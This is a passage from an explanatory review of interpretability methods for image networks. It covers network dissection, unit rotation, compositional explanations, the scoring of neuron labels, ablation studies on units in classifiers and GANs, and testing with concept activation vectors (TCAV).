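An automatic score let the researchers compare many networks. In each network's last convolutional layer, they counted the unique detectors and found the most in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They also found more in networks trained on Places than on ImageNet. The order of the architectures depends partly on size, a bias Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG came first. Tripling conv5 in AlexNet from 256 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors, but going on to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

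The training task strongly affected which concepts the units detected. Some networks were trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or predicting a video's sound. These had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its inputs had no colour.

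Two common training techniques had opposite effects. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. An AlexNet trained without it had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalization rescales each unit's activations over every batch of training images, which speeds up training. Adding it raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but substantially reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the representation so that concepts no longer line up with individual units. However, ResNets use batch normalization throughout and still had the most detectors, so the technique doesn't always lead to a low count.

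### Rotating the units

The guess about batch normalization comes from the paper's best-known experiment, which tested the claim by Szegedy and colleagues that there is "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations". If they were right, a unit that detects lamps would not be special, because almost any direction in the layer would detect something.

Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places and replaced them with 256 random combinations. At each position in the image, let h be the list of 256 activations. They drew a random rotation matrix Q and computed

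r = Qh

so that each entry of r is a weighted sum of all the original units. A rotation preserves lengths and angles and loses no information, since multiplying by the transpose of Q recovers h exactly. If g stands for all the later layers, a network that computes g(Qᵀr) gives the same output as the original on every image. They then dissected the entries of r as though these were units.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. With partial rotations, the count fell gradually as the rotation grew. Ten repetitions on networks trained on Places365 (a version of Places with 365 scene types) and on ImageNet also gave large drops.

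For example, suppose unit 1 reaches 10 on beds, unit 2 reaches 10 on lamps, and each is otherwise at zero. After a 45-degree rotation, one of the new units is 0.71 times the first plus 0.71 times the second. It reaches 7.1 on both beds and lamps, so its mask covers both objects and overlaps less well with either one than the original unit's mask did. A random rotation of 256 units mixes far more than two into each new unit.

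It follows from the algebra that the rotated layer is just as good for classification. It was less obvious that a network could learn equally well from rotated activations. Zhou and colleagues tested this by freezing the lower layers of an AlexNet and retraining the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones.

The experiment refutes the claim that individual units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units, at least for these layers and this measure. It also shows that accuracy alone does not produce interpretable units, because two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ fivefold in their number of unique detectors. Something in training makes individual units match concepts better than random combinations do.

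The result doesn't show that units are the best directions to look at, since they were compared only with random mixtures of the whole layer. It also doesn't show that each unit stands for one thing, since a unit can pass the 0.04 threshold while responding to much else. The result may not carry over to other kinds of network either. Szegedy and colleagues point out that word vectors, the lists of numbers that language networks use for words, are stable only up to a rotation, so there is little reason to expect their individual entries to mean anything.

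The two groups probably disagreed because Szegedy and colleagues judged each direction by only a few top images. The journal version includes a rotated direction that looks like a consistent head detector from its top patches, but its overlap score over the whole dataset is lower than the best single unit's.

### Missing concepts, low scores and correlation

The method can find only concepts that are in the dataset. If a unit responds to the corner of a room, an example that Zhou and colleagues give, Broden has no label for it, and the unit will either fail the test or get the name of something nearby. Units that are too specific have the same problem. A detector of wooden stool legs scores badly because it covers so little of the region labelled "chair". The number of unique detectors therefore measures how well a layer matches Broden, and a layer with a low count may still detect many concepts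 that nobody labelled.

The cut-off of 0.04 is also low. In the earlier example of a 100-pixel mask and a 400-pixel concept, 20 shared pixels are enough to pass, so four fifths of the mask can fall outside the concept. Still, 0.04 is well above chance. For a concept that covers 1% of all pixels, a randomly placed mask would score about 0.003, and few random directions in the rotated layer pass. Bau and colleagues say that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which supports comparisons between networks more than it supports any individual label.

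Labels also depend on the activation threshold. Zhou and colleagues describe one unit that picks out paintings and another that picks out horses. When they loosened the threshold to include weaker activations, the best label for both became "brown". They prefer the strict threshold because it brings out the specific concept. This is reasonable, but a dissection label then describes only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations.

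Finally, a high score shows only that a unit correlates with a label. A unit that responds to pillows will overlap with beds, and even a perfect bed detector may not affect whether the network answers "bedroom". *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a later paper by the network dissection researchers, tested for such effects by ablating units.

### Several filters for one concept

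Network dissection starts from a unit and looks for its concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, started from the concept and looked for the units, or filters, that encode it. A layer has a few hundred filters and a photograph may call for thousands of concepts, so they expected at least some concepts to be spread over several. For each Broden concept, they learned a weight wₖ for every filter in a layer and predicted the concept's region from

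M(x; w) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

Here Aₖ is the filter's map, Tₖ is the same 0.5% threshold as before, the bracket is 1 where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Giving weight to only one filter reduces this to network dissection. They also trained a simpler version that decides only whether the concept appears anywhere in the image.

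On images held back from training, the learned combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for most concepts. In AlexNet's conv5, this was true of 75.7% of concepts for marking the concept's region and 88.1% for detecting its presence. Most of the exceptions were concepts with very few examples or very small objects, where the combination overfitted or trained badly. For marking regions, performance peaked when the combination used 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For detecting presence, scenes needed about 15 filters and most other categories up to 50.

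Single filters also responded to several concepts. One conv5 filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, a coherent category with no everyday name. Filters were also inconsistent across images. In many photographs, the best filter for "dog" did not overlap with the dog at all, often because it never reached its threshold. The usual score hides this inconsistency by pooling all images. Fong and Vedaldi therefore proposed showing examples from each tenth of the score range instead of only the best ones. In these examples, the single-filter masks often made sense only in the higher tenths.

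These results are compatible with the rotation experiment. Single units match concepts better than random directions do, but not as well as learned directions. Units and learned directions are also somewhat related, because for about 82% of concepts in conv5, filters that scored higher on their own also tended to get larger weights in the combination. However, a combination with hundreds of adjustable weights has an advantage over a single filter with none, and *Net2Vec*'s classifiers are probes, so the network may never combine its filters in that way.

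### Logical formulas for units

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) still labelled individual units, but with formulas that joined Broden concepts using AND, OR and NOT. For each unit, they looked for the formula whose region best overlapped with the unit's mask. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search, which repeatedly extends the ten best formulas by one concept and keeps the ten best results.

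In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places, the mean score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some increase is inevitable, because the best formula of up to ten concepts can't fit worse than the best single concept, so individual cases are better evidence. Network dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for it includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields, and scores 0.17. So the unit detects sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single concept.

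Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 69% combined concepts in a meaningful way and 31% were polysemantic. In 28 of the 88 meaningful cases, the words had no obvious connection but the images did. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a detector of vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. A formula can sometimes describe a unit whose concept has no label, but only if a person looks at the images and recognizes what the words have in common.

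They also applied the method to a language network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Several of its units followed crude rules, such as favouring "contradiction" when the first sentence contained the word "man" and the second did not. In the image network, predictions were more accurate when easily explained units were active (a correlation of 0.31), but in the language network they were less accurate (−0.60). Interpretability is therefore not necessarily a good sign, since a unit may be easy to describe because it has learned a shortcut.

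Later work addresses several weaknesses of these formulas. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided a unit's activations into several ranges and found a formula for each, so that the explanation covers more than the highest activations. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that beam search may miss the best formula, and presents a method that is certain to find it. Both network dissection and the formulas still needed images with labelled regions, as *CoSy* (2024) notes. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) instead uses regions that a model marks automatically, and lets the user add or remove concepts after seeing the first results. This largely answers the missing-concept objection, provided that the user can think of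 the concept and the model can mark it correctly.

### How to score an automatic label

Many newer methods don't use a fixed list of concepts. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) surveys those for image networks. MILAN trains a small language network to describe the images that activate a unit most, and Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models to do the same. MAIA is an agent that can also generate or edit images to test hypotheses about a unit. CLIP-Dissect compares a unit's activations with CLIP's scores for how well images match words. Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat.

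These methods give every unit a label, good or bad, so it matters how researchers check the labels. The usual check, from 2014, is to show people the images that activate the unit most and ask whether the label fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) explains that this check can miss labels that are too broad. For example, a unit that responds to pets might be tested on pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Only the first three activate it. The label "animal" fits all three, so it gets the same perfect score as the correct label, "pet", even though the other three pictures also show animals. The check measures only recall, the share of activating images that fit the label. Precision, the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit, is perfect for "dog", which is too narrow. Intersection over union is 0.67 for "dog",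 0.5 for "animal" and 1 only for "pet".

They turned this into two tests of 18 scoring methods. Both tests start from a concept that describes a unit well. The first removes half of the concept's labels at random, which makes it too narrow, and the second adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. They also measured how well each score identified the right concept for units whose function they already knew, such as the output unit for a class. On this measure, 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.

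| Score | Units where it fell, half the labels removed | Units where it fell, labels doubled | Picking the known concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation over top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Only five of the 18 passed both tests, including intersection over union, the overlap score from 2017. Correlation did best overall, probably because it uses the full range of activations, while intersection over union first reduces them to on or off. The bottom row is a shortcut researchers have used for language models, in which half of the sample consists of the unit's top inputs, so it behaves much like recall.

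The tests support the overlap formula, but they don't justify the values 0.005 and 0.04. They also cast doubt on the network dissection paper's human check, which showed raters only top patches and so could not have caught labels that were too broad. Units with known functions are mostly output units, which may be tidier than units in the middle of a network, where labels are most needed.

Computing correlation over all inputs is expensive if people have to supply the labels. In the crowd-sourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated a cost of about $600 for one unit and one label. Their workers were also wrong about 13% of the time, so for a concept present in 10 of 1,000 images, one worker would correctly mark about nine and wrongly mark about 129. To use fewer images, the researchers sampled more often from those where the unit was active and an image-text model predicted the concept,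 then corrected the estimate for this uneven sampling. They also combined several workers' answers using Bayes' rule, taking into account how rare the concept was. Together these steps cut the estimated cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720.

They used the cheaper procedure to compare popular labelling methods on two image networks. Linear Explanations scored highest overall, ahead of the methods that use large language models to write descriptions. Two of the researchers had introduced Linear Explanations in 2024, and its weighted sums of concepts are well suited to a score based on correlation, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the comparison.

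## Removing single units from image networks

Network dissection shows which concept a unit matches, but not whether the unit affects the network's answer. To test this, researchers ablated units, holding each at a fixed value for every image, and measured how far accuracy fell. In a convolutional network, this usually means overwriting the unit's whole activation map. Engineers already pruned units to make networks smaller, but they often retrained the network afterward. Interpretability researchers skip the retraining because it would let other units learn to make up for the missing one.

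### Zero, the mean or another value

Replacing a unit's activation with any constant removes the information it carries about the image, but some constants also do other damage. Suppose unit u stays at 5 on every image, and a later unit computes ReLU(v + u − 5), where v is another unit that is never negative. The later unit normally outputs v. If u is set to zero, it outputs ReLU(v − 5) instead, which is zero for every v up to 5. Accuracy might fall sharply, and the experimenter might conclude that u detects something important, although u carries no information about the image. Replacing u with its mean, 5, would leave the later unit's output unchanged.

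Replacing a unit's activation with its mean can also do more damage than setting it to zero. For example, a unit might be at 10 on one image in ten and at zero on the rest, so that its mean is 1, while a later unit counts anything above 0.5 as a detection. Setting the first unit to zero causes one missed detection in ten images, while setting it to 1 causes nine false detections. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two choices on a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Zero did significantly less damage than the mean, so they used zero throughout. They don't explain the result, but units in such networks pass through ReLU and are often exactly zero, as in this example.

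In transformers, the design behind most current language models, researchers have found the opposite. Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later components read, so zeroing it also removes any constant part they depend on. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was too aggressive, and that a cut-down model had to keep more components to perform well. Using the mean does less damage because it deletes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that does the least harm. Researchers still haven't settled on which value to use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero for its main experiments, although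 it calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", and checks the results by repeating the experiments with means.

### Generalization and class selectivity

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know why some networks generalize to new images while others only memorize their training images. They expected a memorizing network to use more of its capacity, so that removing a random unit would be more likely to destroy something it needed.

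Morcos et al. (2018) shuffled some or all of the training labels to force networks to memorize. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then removed units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals than those trained on true labels. In the two smaller networks, they also added random noise to all units at once, which disturbs random directions instead of single units, and the memorizing networks again lost more accuracy.

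Networks trained on true labels showed a similar pattern. The researchers trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate (the size of the training steps). The five that generalized best withstood removals better than the five that generalized worst. In another set of 192 networks with various training settings, robustness to removal correlated strongly with accuracy on new images (0.914). Robustness is therefore a useful predictor of generalization on this dataset, but the correlation doesn't show that it causes good generalization, since a setting such as the learning rate could affect both.

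The result that caused the most argument was about class selectivity. For each unit, Morcos and colleagues found the class with the highest average activation and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average activation for that class and μ_rest is the average over all other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit with the same average for every class scores 0. If selective units do most of the work, removing them should hurt most. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to hurt less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and in later layers there was no relationship. In the ResNet-50, too, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

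Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units, including activation maximization, "may be misleading". This conclusion goes further than their measurements, because a unit can match a concept without being highly selective for one class. If five of ten classes are vehicles, a unit that detects wheels perfectly, with an activation of 10 for those five classes and zero for the others, has a class selectivity of only 0.38. They acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their results might not extend to it.

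### Small losses overall, large losses for one class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues responded within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objecting to how the damage was measured. Overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies (if every class has the same number of test images), so it can hide a large loss in a single class. For example, a test could have 100 classes with 100 images each, and the network could have one unit that responds to beds and another that responds to edges of any kind.

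| Correct answers lost | Bed unit removed | Edge unit removed |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 20 | 1 |
| Youth hostel | 15 | 1 |
| Each of the other 98 classes | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 10,000 | 35 | 100 |
| Fall in overall accuracy | 0.35 points | 1 point |

Removing the edge unit lowers overall accuracy almost three times as much as removing the bed unit. But removing the bed unit makes the network fail on a fifth of all bedroom images that it might otherwise have got right, while no class loses more than one image in a hundred when the edge unit is removed. Selectivity would predict the worst loss in each column well, but the bottom row poorly.

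Real networks behaved much like this. In an AlexNet trained on Places, removing a bed unit from the last convolutional layer lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. More than half of the units in that layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points, although none lowered overall accuracy by more than about one point. The researchers confirmed that a unit's selectivity predicts overall damage poorly, but found that it predicts the largest loss in any one class fairly well.

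Some class will always be hurt most among 365, whatever is removed, so the researchers ran a control. They rotated the layer at random, as in the network dissection experiment, and removed one rotated direction at a time. This hurt the worst-hit classes less than removing actual units did. In a further test, the researchers used a unit's overlap with labelled concepts to predict which class its removal would hurt most. In networks not used to fit the predictor, the prediction was right for about 39% of units, far better than guessing among 365 classes.

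Pooling units from different layers may also have hidden part of the relationship between selectivity and importance. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirms that selectivity is a poor guide to importance when units from all layers are compared, but notes that typical selectivity differs greatly between layers. When its experiments removed many units from the same layer, one after another, selectivity was correlated with importance.

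### Twenty units for a ski resort

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (*PNAS*, 2020) extended the class-by-class test to groups of units. The network was a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each class, the researchers ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training images, then removed the top units together and tested the network on new images. They scored each class as a two-way choice between that class and everything else, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

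| Units removed | "Ski resort" against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results for the other classes were similar. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on the two-way test to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

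These figures show that a few units account for most of what this layer contributes to recognizing a class, but those units also affect other classes. Misclassifying every ski resort image could lower overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. The actual fall was 0.7 points, so more than half of it came from other classes. One would expect this of units for snow and trees, which are useful for recognizing many scenes. The researchers also found that units important to many classes matched concepts better than units important to one or none.

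Adversarial examples provided a different kind of evidence. When the researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, activation fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and rose in the units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those the removal tests had identified as important for the original and target classes.

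### Switching trees off and doors on

Removing a unit from a classifier can show that the network depends on it, but the only visible effect is a wrong answer. In a network that produces images, the experimenter can see what has gone missing. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a second network learns to tell those images from photographs. In generators trained on scenes such as churches, kitchens and conference rooms, it found units whose activation maps overlapped with trees or doors in the finished image. These units are computed before the image, so they cannot be detecting anything in it. They may help to produce the trees or doors, or they may only be active whenever other units produce them.

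To find out, Bau and colleagues forced sets of units off, by setting them to zero, and on, by setting them to their average value where the object appears. They measured

effect = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

where x_on and x_off are the two altered images, s is 1 for a pixel that a separate labelling model marks as the object and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over many images and positions. They divided this by how common the object normally is. Trying every possible set of units would take far too long, so they gave each unit a strength between 0 and 1, adjusted all the strengths by gradient ascent to increase the effect, penalized large strengths, and kept the top 20 units.

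Switching off tree units removed trees from pictures of churches and left the buildings intact. In the later *PNAS* study, switching off the 20 units that overlapped most with trees reduced the number of tree pixels the generator produced by 53.3%. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Switching on door units added doors whose size and style suited the building, but only in plausible places, such as on brickwork or over a window, and not in the sky or on a tree. Bau and colleagues traced the change through the later layers and found that its effect was weaker where no door appeared, but they could not say how the network suppressed it.

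They also spent about ten minutes looking through the images that most activated each unit, and found 20 units that were active where the pictures had visible flaws. Removing these units reduced the pictures' distance from real photographs, on a standard measure, from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. The improvement for ordinary output is probably smaller, because the test used images on which the faulty units were especially active.

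In conference rooms, removing units mostly eliminated people, curtains and windows, but it only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that a conference room must have chairs. A simpler possibility is that removing 20 units was not enough. The same researchers counted 65 units that matched sofas in a living-room generator. If tables and chairs have as many, most of those units stayed on.

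### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows how a trained network copes without a unit that was present throughout training. It cannot show whether the network had to develop such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training. They took the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, and added a term for selectivity:

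loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity)

Training penalizes selective units when α is negative, rewards them when α is positive, and is normal when α is zero. For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, normal training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in normal training. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%. For another network, trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy did not fall when selectivity was reduced by a factor of 2.5, and it fell by about two points when selectivity was reduced by a factor of 20.

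A network might satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to directions across several units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for its most class-selective directions. The penalty made these less selective too, so it did more than move selectivity out of single units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum selectivity hardly changed, which suggests that some class-selective directions remained near the output.

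This is strong evidence that image classifiers can do without much of the class selectivity they normally learn. It doesn't contradict the finding about the bed unit, because a network that could have learned to recognize bedrooms in some other way may still depend on a unit for beds after normal training. Interpretation usually aims to explain the network that exists. The experiment also used the same selectivity index as in 2018, so it provides little evidence about units for wheels, snow or other things that many classes share.

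### Spare copies and testable claims

Redundancy can make an important property look unimportant. Suppose two units both reach 5 when there is a bed, and the next layer answers "bedroom" when their sum is above 4. Removing either one changes nothing, so a test that removes one unit at a time scores both as zero, even though removing both eliminates the answer. Training can encourage such copies. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to dropout by storing the same information in several places. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout directly to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any one unit did much less harm to the class it affected most. Removing units in groups helps, but there are too many groups to test them all.

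If removing a unit has little effect, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property the unit responds to. A large effect may come from replacing the unit's activation with an unnatural value. The best results show a specific pattern that neither problem would easily produce. For example, removing a bed unit lowers accuracy on bedrooms and hostels more than on other scenes, and removing tree units from an image generator takes away trees but leaves buildings in place.

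Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, asked for predictions of this kind. They complained that researchers too often relied on attractive pictures without stating what result would prove them wrong. Their example of a very weak hypothesis is that selective neurons are "the foundation" of network function, which no experiment could refute. A better hypothesis is that removing selective units will lower accuracy. The strong version is that removing units for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the units are. It also includes a comparison with removing a direction for curves that runs across many units. If removing the direction does more damage, the network relies more on the distributed code.

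They named *GAN Dissection* as a good example of a causal test. Zhou and colleagues had also come close to the strong version two years earlier. They related selectivity to the loss in particular classes and compared units with other directions, although those directions were random rather than matched to a concept. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) returns to this standard and concludes that causal and mechanistic methods meet it more often than others do, but still often lack a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure.

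Researchers were routinely overwriting units before the circuits articles began in 2020. They had done it in classifiers and image generators by the end of 2018, and Lakretz and colleagues did it in a language network in 2019. The experiments on image networks measured the effect on the output, and in one case on the activations of later layers, but did not trace the individual weights that carried a unit's effect.

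## Concept activation vectors: testing a network for a chosen concept

Ablating a unit can test a network's use of a concept only if some unit matches that concept. An auditor checking whether a classifier relies on gender, or a doctor checking whether one relies on aneurysms in the retina, may find no such unit, and a fixed dataset such as Broden may have no label for the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) lets users define a concept by supplying examples. Its method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), finds a direction for the concept in a trained network and measures whether a small step in that direction raises the score for a class.

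### From example images to a score

The user collects a set of images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. The user runs both sets through the network and records each image's activations in one layer. (For a convolutional layer, these are the values of every channel at every position, joined into one long list.) The user then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector is the vector at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the side with the concept images. Kim and colleagues scale it to length 1.

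Up to this point the method is a linear probe, which shows only that the concept is decodable. The next step tests whether the class score depends on it. Let f(x) be the list of activations for image x, and let h be the function by which the later layers turn those activations into the score for a class such as "zebra". The sensitivity of the score to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

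where v is the concept vector and ∇h is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each unit. Suppose the layer has three units, the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1, 0.5), and the vector for stripes is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then

S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4

A small step towards stripes raises the zebra score, so this photograph counts as positive. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs that count as positive, so if 70 of 100 zebra photographs do, the TCAV score is 0.70. A TCAV score near 1 means that a small step towards the concept raises the class score for almost every photograph, and one near 0 means that it lowers the class score for almost every photograph. A TCAV score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

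The TCAV score doesn't depend on how large each derivative is. If S were 0.001 for all 100 photographs, the score would be 1.00. If S were 10 for 70 of them and −0.1 for the rest, the score would be 0.70, although stripes matter far more in the second case. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead. A derivative also describes only the effect of tiny changes. If a network's zebra score rises with stripes up to some level and then stays flat, a photograph full of stripes has a derivative of zero and doesn't count as positive, even though the zebra score would fall sharply without the stripes.

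### Random sets and relative vectors

Any two sets of images produce a vector, even two random sets. To catch meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a different random set each time, and compute a TCAV score for each run. They then use a two-sided t-test, corrected for testing two hypotheses, to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. "Dotted" had a high score for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet, but the test removed it. "Striped" was always the most important texture for zebras among the vectors that passed.

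Using many runs makes the test easier to pass, because even a negligible difference from the chance score of 0.5 can become statistically significant. If the scores averaged 0.52 and typically varied by 0.1 from run to run, 500 runs would give t = 0.02 / (0.1/√500) ≈ 4.5, which is highly significant. The runs also change only the random images and reuse the same concept images, so the test can't show whether a different set of striped photographs would have given another answer.

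Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar vectors. To separate them, the user can train the classifier to distinguish one concept from other concepts instead of from random images, which produces a relative vector. A relative vector for stripes, for example, comes from training the classifier to distinguish striped images from dotted and meshed ones. Many of the published results use relative vectors, so they show which of the listed concepts mattered most, but not how much any of them mattered on its own.

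### Fire engines, aprons and dumbbells

Before testing any classes, Kim and colleagues checked that the vectors matched their labels. They sorted photographs of stripes by how closely their activations aligned with a vector for "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes. They also ran activation maximization on the vectors, and the vector for knitted texture produced a knitted-looking pattern.

They then tested GoogLeNet and a later version of it, Inception V3. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The networks were also sensitive to gender and race, although neither was among their labels. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and images of people of one race were relevant to "ping-pong ball", more strongly in layers near the output. Using just 30 search-engine images per concept, they found that "arms" was the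 most important of the concepts they tried for "dumbbell". Researchers at Google had noticed in 2015 that a synthetic image of a dumbbell included an arm holding it, and TCAV provided a way to measure this association.

Results like these match what people expect, so they are weak evidence for the method. A better test needs a network for which the right answer is known. Kim and colleagues built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. They trained four networks on versions of the dataset with different rates of wrong captions. A network trained on reliable captions could learn to classify pictures by the caption and ignore the object, so they tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the object.

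All four networks recognized cabs mainly from the picture. For cucumbers, some depended more on the caption, and the networks used the picture more as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" followed the same pattern. This is the paper's strongest evidence, though it covers a few classes and two concepts that look nothing alike. It doesn't test whether the method can separate concepts that usually occur together.

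Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged saliency maps from the same networks. Each person saw four images at a time with their saliency maps, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The maps conveyed the right answer only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The study shows that people misread saliency maps, but it doesn't show whether they would do better with concept scores, because nobody in it saw TCAV results.

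*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing that. People who saw an explanation made of eight concepts predicted a network's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw example images. Given how much results varied between participants, this is little or no advantage. The explanations used weighted lists of concepts rather than TCAV scores, so the comparison with TCAV is indirect.

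### A network and a doctor disagree

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (no disease) to 4. At grade 4, the concepts that doctors use for diagnosis had high scores and an irrelevant concept had a low score. At grade 1, the network was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2.

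The network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2, so the finding may help explain that error. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like the network to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1. This is a good example of why user-defined concepts are useful, since general image datasets don't label features like these aneurysms. But only one doctor reviewed the results, and nobody tested whether changing the network's use of aneurysms removed the errors.

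### Two image collections, two vectors

A concept vector depends on the images used to define it. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed vectors for 32 concepts in a network that classifies scenes, once with labelled images from the ADE20k collection and once with images from Pascal. Both sets detected their concepts fairly well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock".

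Two nearly unrelated vectors can both detect rocks. Suppose two units each reach 1 when there is a rock and stay at 0 otherwise. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both detect rocks perfectly, yet the cosine between them is 0. If the gradient for some class is (1, −0.5), the first vector gives a sensitivity of 1 and the second gives −0.5, so rocks seem to raise the class score under one vector and lower it under the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the image collections explain their result. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images. They recommend choosing concept images that resemble the network's training data.

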